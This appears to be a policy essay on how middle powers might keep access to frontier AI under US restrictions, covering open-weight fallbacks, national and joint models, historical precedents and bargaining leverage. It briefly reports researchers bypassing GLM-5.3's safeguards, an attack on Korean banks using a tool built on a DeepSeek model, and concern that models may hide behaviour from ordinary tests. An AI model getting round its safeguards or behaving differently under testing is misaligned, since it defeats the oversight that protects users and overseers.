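Both superpowers can make open-weight models a less attractive fallback. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

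There is evidence for the warning. Over a few days in September and October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial firms, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. But this evidence concerns what attackers can do with the weights, and they will keep their copies whatever a ministry decides. The chairs' other worry, that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, is more relevant to a government thinking of running one.

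*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. The recommendations are addressed to Americans, but if Congress adopted them, a Korean or German firm bidding for US federal work would presumably have to keep Chinese models out of that work too, and Washington could ask allies to copy the rule.

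After reports in July that the administration might restrict Chinese open-weight models, two groups of technology companies argued publicly against restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models compete with the open ones, argued for restrictions in Washington that week, Woodward and Rogoyski report. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The group representing start-ups had asked officials to distinguish between a service that a Chinese company operates and a copy of the weights that someone else runs on their own machines. A middle power relying on Chinese open-weight models as a fallback would want allied governments to adopt that distinction.

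Beijing could also limit supply. The House report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the machines and staff to run them, in case the weights are no longer available to download. Storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing, so governments have little reason to delay saving the weights, though a stored copy doesn't entitle them to later versions.

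### A national model below the frontier

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. Better training methods alone halve the computation needed roughly every eight months, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs about the same. Many states can therefore afford their own model if they accept that it will trail the leading ones.

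South Korea has done more with this approach than most. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing domestic consortia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the science ministry's count of four Korean models from the first half of 2026 on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. The count for all of 2025 was eight for South Korea, 35 for China and 59 for the United States. The Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

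Japan has chosen a narrower target. Noetra, a company selected by a government agency, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots, factories and logistics. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, the chips would cost $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion, though the true price may well be higher because Rubin is a newer generation.

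On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this €30 billion, which would be spent over several years, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Europe also pays roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. The EU is paying for buildings and chips, so someone still has to decide who trains what on them.

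Brookings points to a commercial problem with all such programmes. Near-frontier Chinese models are available for almost nothing, so few customers will pay for a slightly worse general-purpose model just because it is Korean or French. A national model has more to offer where foreign developers have little interest or no data, as with smaller languages or the records of a country's own factories. Building one also trains people who can run and test other people's models. These are good reasons to have a programme, but they do little to help a government that wants to replace Mythos.

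### A joint frontier project

The most detailed case for building a frontier model together is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford institute. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. Training a model costs the same whether ten million or a billion people use it, so partners can split the cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Each member still has to buy the chips to run the model for its own population, so it pays a share of the training cost plus all of the inference cost set out above.

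Abecassis and colleagues project the costs by extending past growth rates:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

These figures cover one run and one cluster. A leading laboratory does many experiments and may train several large models a year. The blueprint also cites much higher forecasts, including a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that a single run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

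The blueprint argues that good choices can make up for some missing scale, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came near the frontier with less money. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. That figure overstates the talent available to the coalition, because it includes people who left long ago for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to come back. The timetable has also slipped. In November 2025 the blueprint counted on five European gigafactories delivering more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the tender did not open until July 2026.

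Anton Leicht's estimate, given in an interview with Reed (2026) recorded a week after the June order, is far higher. He put the price at something like $500 billion over four years and about three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, and expected it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The estimates differ because Leicht is pricing a whole programme to catch up with the leaders and stay level, while Abecassis and colleagues price its parts. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures allow a rough check. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, three million chips need about four to five and a half gigawatts, and at nearly $40 billion a gigawatt the data centres would cost $156 billion to $216 billion. The rest of the $500 billion would have to cover research staff, electricity, failed experiments and replacement chips, which is plausible for four years but leaves a wide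 margin of error.

Leicht thinks that Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could together afford to build a frontier model, but that they probably won't. He can't imagine a treasury borrowing for a speculative model that has no obvious buyers and that Washington would try to stop. Earlier in the same conversation, he listed middle powers retreating into building their own models as a bad outcome, because they would neglect the things they do well and that the American industry needs. He sees the joint project as the only sure protection if the frontier matters enormously and the United States proves unreliable, and every other strategy as a bet that one of those conditions is false.

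Governments have so far agreed to much less than funding a frontier model. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI in February 2026 and launched an alliance for sovereign technology, but a declaration of intent does not commit either country to paying for a frontier training run. Even modest coalitions may face American objections. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

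### Which fallbacks still need American chips

All of them do at present, though a chip embargo would hurt some much sooner than others. A state that already owns the machines to run an open-weight model could keep using them for years after Washington stopped sales. The embargo would affect it only when the chips wore out or demand outgrew them.

Noetra is more exposed, because it is still waiting for most of what it needs, and each new generation of models will require new chips. The joint project is the most exposed of the three. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to "U.S.-produced GPUs". Leicht adds that the project would depend on American coding agents, which now do much of the work inside the leading laboratories. A European team without them would fall further behind every month. Leicht also doubts that an administration that found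 Fable too dangerous for foreigners would license three million chips for them to build their own model.

China's Huawei also makes AI accelerators, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using the company's Ascend chips could break American export rules. Brookings suggests stockpiling accelerators, supporting Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and designing chips for running models rather than training them. It says none of these steps would close the gap in computing power at the frontier.

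### What states built when suppliers refused

Some governments that were refused access to other technologies built their own. The cases below are famous partly because the builders succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often refused states gave up.

| Project | Decision | Working product | Years | Cost | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco (uranium) | 1970 | about 1977 | 7 | built in stages | later justification |
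| Eurodif (uranium) | 1973 | 1979 | 6 | above $1.2bn | later justification |
| Ariane (rocket) | 1973 | 1979 | 6 | about 2bn francs budgeted | part of the cause |
| Galileo (navigation) | 2002 | 2016 | 14 | about €10bn | feared, never happened |
| NavIC (navigation) | 2006 | 2016 | 10 | 14.2bn rupees (about $300m) | disputed |
| PARAM (supercomputer) | 1988 | 1991 | 3 | 300m rupees (about $20m) | main cause |

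Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope that splits easily. Into the 1970s the United States was almost the only Western seller of enrichment, and in 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants had no capacity left. Europe's own enrichment projects began before that decision, although Europeans often describe them as a response to it. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970 to exploit centrifuges they were already developing, and France set up Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in 1973. The American refusal of new orders, and later the interruption of American fuel for India's Tarapur plant, helped to justify the expense of the European projects and bring them customers. By the mid-1980s the United States had lost about half of the Western market.

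Joining a consortium did not guarantee supply either. Iran lent more than $1 billion towards the Eurodif plant in the 1970s for a right to a tenth of its output, and after the 1979 revolution it never received any of the uranium. Suppliers also face a greater risk of leaks when a dangerous technology has a second source. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco programme, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons.

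**Symphonie and Ariane.** France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, but Europe had no rocket that could launch them. The United States put them into orbit in 1974 and 1975 on condition that they remained experimental, so that they could not compete with Intelsat, the international satellite operator in which American interests were strongest. French officials have cited the episode ever since as the reason for Ariane. It strengthened France's position in 1973, when European ministers approved the rocket and France took on more than 60 per cent of the cost. But European governments had been working on a joint launcher since the early 1960s, and that rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, about seventeen years after work on Europa began.

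Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems. That seems right for Galileo, the European system, since Washington never cut Europe off. The European Commission also wanted a European industry and a system under civilian control. Private investors were supposed to pay two-thirds of Galileo's deployment cost, but they withdrew in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. Under the EU's AI gigafactory tender, private investors are expected to supply the same share.

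Indian accounts trace NavIC, a regional navigation system of seven satellites, to the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when the United States is said to have refused India GPS data. The evidence for the refusal consists mostly of later press accounts, and the government approved the programme only seven years after the war. The first satellites still depended on atomic clocks from a Swiss supplier, and several of the clocks failed in orbit. India launched its first domestically made clock in 2023.

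**The Cray and PARAM.** In the 1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that the machine would help with nuclear weapons and missiles, and in 1987 it offered a less powerful version under restrictions. India bought that one, but in 1988 it also founded C-DAC, a government computing centre, and gave it three years to build an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC finished the machine, PARAM, on time in 1991. Of all these projects, this one followed most directly from a refusal. It was quick because C-DAC linked many cheap processors instead of copying the Cray's few very fast custom ones. The processors were British-made transputers that anyone could buy, so the US restrictions on the Cray did not stop India from getting them.

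### Why a frontier model may be harder to copy

Eurodif and Galileo arrived late but could still replace what they were built to replace. Eurodif's uranium in 1979 was as useful in a reactor as American uranium would have been in 1973, and Galileo gave accurate positions in 2016 even though GPS had done so for decades. But a frontier model that takes six years to build would no longer be at the frontier, because the leaders will have moved on several generations. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times since 2020. The leaders' progress also helps anyone content with older capabilities, so the first two fallbacks keep getting cheaper while the joint project keeps getting more expensive.

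Parts would also be harder to get. India could buy transputers and Europe could develop its own rocket engines, but advanced AI chips are a chokepoint, an input that few can provide and others cannot quickly replace. The United States, the state refusing the model, also controls who may buy the chips, so a coalition would need its permission to buy them for an alternative. Ariane and Eurodif also had customers waiting, including Europe's own satellite operators and France's growing fleet of reactors, while a new general-purpose model has to compete with free ones.

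A partnership trying to catch up has some advantages. Much of the science is public, researchers can move, and a finished model, unlike an enrichment plant, can be copied for each member at almost no cost. Even if the partnership ended up three months behind, it would own a model that nobody else could switch off.

China is the strongest evidence that a country denied access can still build models close to the frontier. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since October 2022, yet China's open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only months. But China started with far more resources than any middle power has. According to Epoch AI, China had the equivalent of about 231,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 combined. The House committees also attribute much of China's apparent progress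 to distillation through fraudulent accounts. A coalition that caught up this way would be doing what American suppliers say they restrict access to prevent.

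## Finding what the supplier needs

A middle power can get better terms by improving its fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal, or by holding something the supplier would hate to lose. The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. In its simplest version, each side gets its fallback plus half of the extra value the deal creates for the two sides together.

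Suppose an access deal is worth 100 in total. Without it, the supplier would still have 60, because it could sell the same computing power at home, and the buyer would have 10 from an older open-weight model. The gain from the deal is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If they split it equally, each side gets 15 on top of its fallback, which leaves the buyer with 25 and the supplier with 75.

| Change | Deal worth | Supplier's fallback | Buyer's fallback | Buyer gets | Supplier gets |
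|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Buyer's fallback improves | 100 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Supplier's fallback worsens | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Buyer adds something to the deal | 120 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 85 |
| Buyer threatens a step that would cost each side 20 | 100 | 40 | −10 | 25 | 75 |

The buyer gets half of the deal's worth plus half of the difference between its fallback and the supplier's. Raising its own fallback by 20 therefore gains it 10, and so does lowering the supplier's by 20. A government that paid 15 for the better fallback would lose 5 if the deal went through, but would be 5 better off after a cutoff. A threat that would hurt both sides equally gains the buyer nothing. If the buyer instead offers something the supplier needs, both end up better off.

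The model assumes that both sides know these numbers and keep their word. It also includes only one supplier, whereas a buyer of American AI deals with both a firm and a government, which have different things to lose. Anthropic lost eighteen days of sales of its best public model because of the June order, while the Commerce Department lost very little, so something a firm badly wants may not influence the US government at all.

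### Indonesia's virus samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills about half of those known to have caught it. For decades, laboratories had sent influenza samples to a WHO network, which tracked how the viruses were changing and passed strains to vaccine makers. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to an Australian company that developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO then acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that sent them. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave their samples away and companies turned them into vaccines those countries could not afford.

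Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February 2007, and in March the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine. Neither step ended the stand-off. In May the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, reached a last-minute compromise that asked WHO's director-general to establish an H5N1 vaccine stockpile, convene experts to draft standard terms for sharing viruses, and call an intergovernmental meeting on sharing the benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, but at the time *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* described the basic dispute as unresolved.

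Both sides argued from international law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples and cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which a state can demand agreed terms before anyone uses its genetic resources. Fidler thinks Indonesia was probably right that no treaty obliged it to share the samples when the dispute began. He also thinks the convention suits the case poorly, because its drafters wanted to protect plants and animals that a country had looked after, whereas Indonesia was trying to eradicate this virus. The American delegation argued that withholding samples would violate WHO's revised health regulations, which came into force in June 2007. Those regulations require states to provide "public health information", and lawyers disagreed about whether a virus sample is information.

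### What the companies signed

In 2011 the Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It asks little of governments, which only "should urge" manufacturers to set vaccine aside, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022). The binding part is a contract with WHO that any company, university or laboratory outside the WHO network must sign to receive the viruses. Under the model contract that WHO drew up, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments:

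- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced;
- reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve an agreed number of treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties.

The parties can negotiate the 10 per cent figure between 5 and 20. The phrase "as it is produced" matters because, in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, poorer countries got donated vaccine only after paying governments had received their orders or found that they had too much. Disputes go to binding arbitration, and a signatory can pass the viruses on only to others who have signed. A company that chose antivirals and licences would still promise no vaccine, and the model text leaves duration, termination and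 liability for the parties to settle.

According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, fifteen makers of vaccines and antivirals have signed, including five multinationals and the largest manufacturer in the developing world. Two large diagnostics companies and 76 academic and research institutions have also signed, and 29 of the institutions voluntarily offered a contribution. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the result is about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine output, up to five million antiviral treatments and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

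Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. WHO has collected about $350 million this way and used it to help 86 countries prepare for an influenza pandemic. The vaccine promises, by contrast, will not be tested until the next influenza pandemic.

The Framework has two large gaps. It covers only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim on COVID-19 vaccines, most of which went first to rich countries that had ordered early. It also ties the contract to physical samples. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review of national rules, points out that the Framework's definition of shared materials excludes genetic sequences. A company that can work from a published sequence may therefore never need to sign. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has had the bargaining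 power the negotiators expected.

### The unfinished pathogen-sharing annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20 per cent of their output during a pandemic under binding contracts, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The agreement cannot take effect until states settle an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which is to contain the details. They missed the May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year.

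The main dispute is over when obligations begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals. The Africa Group would let the countries that supply pathogens keep control of samples and raw data, and would bind users early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several levels of access. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that blanket obligations from the first stage of research would burden small companies and push scientists to get pathogens elsewhere.

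At the talks in September 2026, almost every regional bloc that spoke asked for standard contracts. Indonesia, now speaking for a larger group of developing countries, answered the charge that this was "transactional" by saying, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Cullinan reports that the EU opposes such contracts. According to Buder, whose account is more precise, the EU's own proposal also contains binding contracts, and the dispute is over whether the annex should include their full text or only minimum terms from which WHO would negotiate with each company.

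Another round of talks ended on 13 November with governments again promising to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A draft quoted in Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) suggests they may leave influenza out of the annex, so the 2011 Framework could remain the only working bargain of this kind for some time.

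### Why withholding worked, and what it cost

Vaccine makers and surveillance laboratories needed current strains of H5N1, and Indonesia had some that nobody else could supply. Rich countries also feared a pandemic, so the missing samples were a problem for them too. Indonesia's demands were cheap by comparison, since $28 million a year is a small sum for the world's influenza companies. Other developing countries had the same grievance and supported Indonesia. Experts had pointed out the shortage of vaccine for poor countries before 2006, but Fidler credits Indonesia's use of the samples with changing the politics.

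A country can quickly lose exclusive control of something a supplier needs. In 2016, Brazilian law on genetic resources slowed foreign researchers' access to Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, negotiating terms with Brazil became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect their own samples.

For most of 2007, the world tracked H5N1 without samples from one of the countries it had hit hardest. Indonesia was risking its own people's safety as well as everyone else's, because Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if the virus had started to spread easily between people. No pandemic came, and it was partly luck that the confrontation did so little harm. The Framework took another four years to negotiate, and its benefits go to developing countries generally, although Indonesia bore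 the risk of the confrontation.

Indonesia also lost no export earnings by withholding samples, and WHO had few ways to retaliate. A government that stopped exports of chipmaking machines would lose one of its biggest industries and risk retaliation from the United States.

### What middle powers hold in AI

Middle powers control several things that American AI companies or the American government need. The replacement times below are rough estimates based on how long similar factories and machines have taken to build.

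| Holding | Main holders | Time to replace | How Washington or the firms could retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, with German optics | ten years or more | withhold American parts |
| Memory chips | South Korea | two to four years | tariffs; limits on Korean factories in China |
| Materials | Japan, Germany | one to five years | tariffs; licences for AI chips |
| Energy and sites | Gulf and Nordic states, Canada | one to three years | refuse chips for the site |
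| Capital | Gulf and Norwegian state funds, Japanese investors | months in good markets | block the investment |
| Paying users | EU, Japan, India and others | weeks while chips are scarce | cut off access |
| Regulated markets | mainly the EU | no equivalent, but firms can stay out | tariffs; late or no releases |
| Diplomatic and military support | Britain, Japan, Australia, NATO members | years to decades | weaken security guarantees |

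**Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon for the most advanced chips, and it took about two decades to turn the idea into a product. But a Dutch embargo would first hurt ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who make the chips that American firms design. Machines already installed would keep working for a while, though they depend on ASML for parts and service. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in California, and Brookings notes that American export rules cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's sales, the United States could therefore stop the company from building new machines at about the same time.

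AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Micron could expand, but a new memory factory takes years to build, so South Korea's bargaining position is strongest during a shortage. But South Korea relies on American troops, and its chipmakers need American permission to re-equip their factories in China, which limits how hard it can bargain.

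**Materials.** Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive chemicals used with ASML's machines and make about half of the world's silicon wafers. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, Korean companies had learned to buy less from it.

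**Energy and sites.** According to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, data centres abroad would ease the shortage of computing power and strengthen American AI firms against their own government. That government threatened Anthropic when the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance. But many countries have land and power to offer, and a site is of little use for AI without American chips.

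Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest in the leading developers once they list on the stock market, in return for guaranteed access. At the start of June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to list. But that may be the wrong moment to invest, because a listed company can raise money from anyone. Someone who buys its shares on the exchange pays the previous shareholder, so the company has no reason to promise anything in return. A state fund has more to bargain with when a firm needs new money and few others are offering it. Washington can also review foreign stakes in American companies and block them on security grounds.

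**Paying users.** Forethought also recommends rapid adoption, since a firm with many foreign customers loses more by cutting them off. But adoption also increases what the customers would lose, so it improves the buyer's position only if the firm's loss grows faster. While chips are scarce, the firm can resell the freed capacity within weeks. A government can limit its own loss by writing software that can switch between suppliers.

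**Regulated markets.** No other market can replace the EU's, and access to it has changed how American technology companies behave. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that this leverage has started to fail, because companies will no longer accept everything Brussels imposes as a condition of selling there. Threatening to exclude a model is also a poor way to get access to it.

The US government needs diplomatic and military support that no AI firm can provide. It cannot keep chipmaking tools from China without the Netherlands and Japan, which both tightened their export controls in 2023. American forces also depend on bases and intelligence partners that took decades to establish. Of the things middle powers can withhold, this support matters most to the government, though not to the firms, and retaliation for withholding it would be the most dangerous. In March 2025 the United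 States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. Countries that depend on American protection, such as Taiwan and Poland, can hardly threaten to end their cooperation.

### Whether to use them as threats

Forethought makes the boldest case for pressure. It expects American firms to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and thinks Washington needs its allies to stay ahead of China. It argues that allies should support the United States and insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they should turn to China, which would ultimately mean threatening to sell it the chips and equipment that now go to the United States. Forethought concedes that governments are nowhere near considering this.

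Forethought also worries that the United States may one day no longer need its allies. In the bargaining model, the United States would then do nearly as well without a deal as with one. Forethought proposes that allies demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this if it had a choice, and once it no longer needed its allies, they would have little leverage to demand it. Forethought itself lists objections to strengthening middle powers, including a higher risk of war and more difficulty containing biological weapons.

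*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) takes a milder version of this view. The article sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost all of these futures, and most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large. In the bargaining model, this is because a large gap leaves the buyer with a poor fallback, so the buyer needs the supplier to have a poor one too.

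Brookings warns against using lithography, memory and materials to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It says Washington might respond by attaching conditions to AI chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, using security relationships as leverage, or imposing trade measures on semiconductors. Brookings would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, since it gives each side a reason for restraint.

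The two camps disagree mainly about whether threatening to withhold lithography machines adds anything. American officials already know who makes the machines, so they count in a negotiation even if nobody mentions them. Japan's chemical restrictions support Brookings, since they pushed South Korea to find substitutes. Indonesia's case supports Forethought, because years of polite concern about vaccine access had achieved little before it stopped sending samples. But WHO could not replace those samples or punish Indonesia for withholding them. Lithography machines are the hardest of the AI holdings to replace, but the Dutch are very exposed to retaliation.

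The threat to side with China looks weak for another reason. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that if the great powers treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with countries that are both indispensable and trustworthy, which includes enforcing export controls. A country that sold chipmaking tools to China would lose that trust. If the great powers treat AI as an ordinary export, a middle power mostly needs enough income to buy it, so the threat is unnecessary. The threat makes some sense only for a state that has already lost access and doesn't expect it back, and even that state can download Chinese open-weight models without giving China anything in return.

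Leicht's *Roadmap* suggests that middle powers offer the United States something in exchange for continued access. If AI multiplies what factories and laboratories produce, it adds more in countries with large industries. Germany or Japan could offer to use American models in their factories, which would help the alliance compete with China. Leicht wants governments to negotiate early because terms will worsen as AI becomes more important.

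Offers have a weakness too, since a supplier may lose interest once it has what it needs. After a data centre is running or a fund has paid for its shares, the buyer has much less to withhold. Memory chips and spare parts remain useful in negotiations because the supplier needs more of them every year. A government with a choice should tie its access to that kind of continuing supply, preferably in a private understanding, because a public threat would give Washington a reason to subsidise replacements.

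### Why coalitions form and fail

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that middle powers negotiate as a bloc instead of relying on one superpower. It suggests appealing to the interest AI companies share with their customers in keeping clients' trust and avoiding system-wide disruption. The EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others already share information about AI risks through a network, but they did not design it for political action.

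A supplier can often break a bloc by offering one member a separate deal to leave. Suppose, as in the model, that three states together lower the supplier's fallback from 60 to 40. The supplier loses 10, and the states gain 10 between them, or about 3.3 each. If the bloc needs all three, the supplier can offer one of them 5 to drop out. That state gains more than it would have in the bloc, the other two gain nothing, and the supplier loses 5 instead of 10. Each member can foresee this, so each has a reason to make its own deal first.

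This danger is greatest when members offer the same thing. If Norway refused to host a data centre, Canada or the Emirates could host it instead. States with different chokepoints are harder to play off against each other, because South Korean memory can't replace Dutch machines. But one country would then suffer the retaliation while all of them got access, much as Indonesia took the risk in 2007 and shared the benefits.

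Europe has trouble cooperating even without outside pressure. Brookings describes member states competing over who will host computing power, whose company will lead, who will pay and who will get the jobs. France opposed joining Pax Silica before the EU signed in June.

The developing countries in the pathogen talks have held together better. Their Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, India, China and South Africa, and the Africa Group has its own detailed proposal. They already have a forum in WHO, and none of them knows where the next dangerous pathogen will appear. Any member could end up holding the samples or needing the vaccine, so the same rules suit all of them. In AI, the Netherlands already knows that it has the lithography machines and that most of its partners don't. Before asking the Dutch to put ASML at risk, those partners would have to agree on how to compensate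 the Netherlands for any damage.

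## Getting promised help paid for: the nuclear case

A coalition that wins a promise of help still has to get someone to pay for it. In the 1950s and 1960s, developing states won a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology, which is now part of a treaty with 191 members. Much of that help comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency also applies safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Every IAEA member has to pay a share of the cost of inspections, but each decides how much to give for the help.

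David Fischer's history of the agency traces this arrangement from the first speech to the budgets of the 1990s. Fischer, a South African diplomat, took part in the talks on its founding Statute and then worked for the agency.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give part of their fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to an international pool. The agency would distribute it to civilian projects, and weapon stocks would shrink as the pool grew. Fischer's *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind. He judges that none was likely to be achieved soon when the agency started work in 1957.

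Moscow first objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, doubted this, and one of his officials had to explain that the Soviet foreign minister was better informed on the technical question. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found". The Soviet Union joined the talks anyway in July 1955. In October 1956 the United States offered the agency uranium containing 5,000 kilograms of the fissile isotope, and promised to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960.

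The pool never formed. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and apply its own inspections. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, while the agency brokered small quantities of material for research and, later, a few reactors. Countries still got nuclear technology, but on terms that each supplier set with each buyer.

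American officials had security reasons for wanting control. In 1956 they acknowledged that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it, since the technology they were exporting could also serve a weapons programme. John Hall, who ran the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the United States should give up the policy. He decided against it because suppliers less concerned about the spread of weapons would fill the gap.

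### Seats and inspections in the Statute talks

Eight states that had nuclear technology or uranium wrote the first draft of the IAEA Statute in Washington. Brazil, India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union joined them in February 1956, and over eight weeks the twelve states produced a text close to today's.

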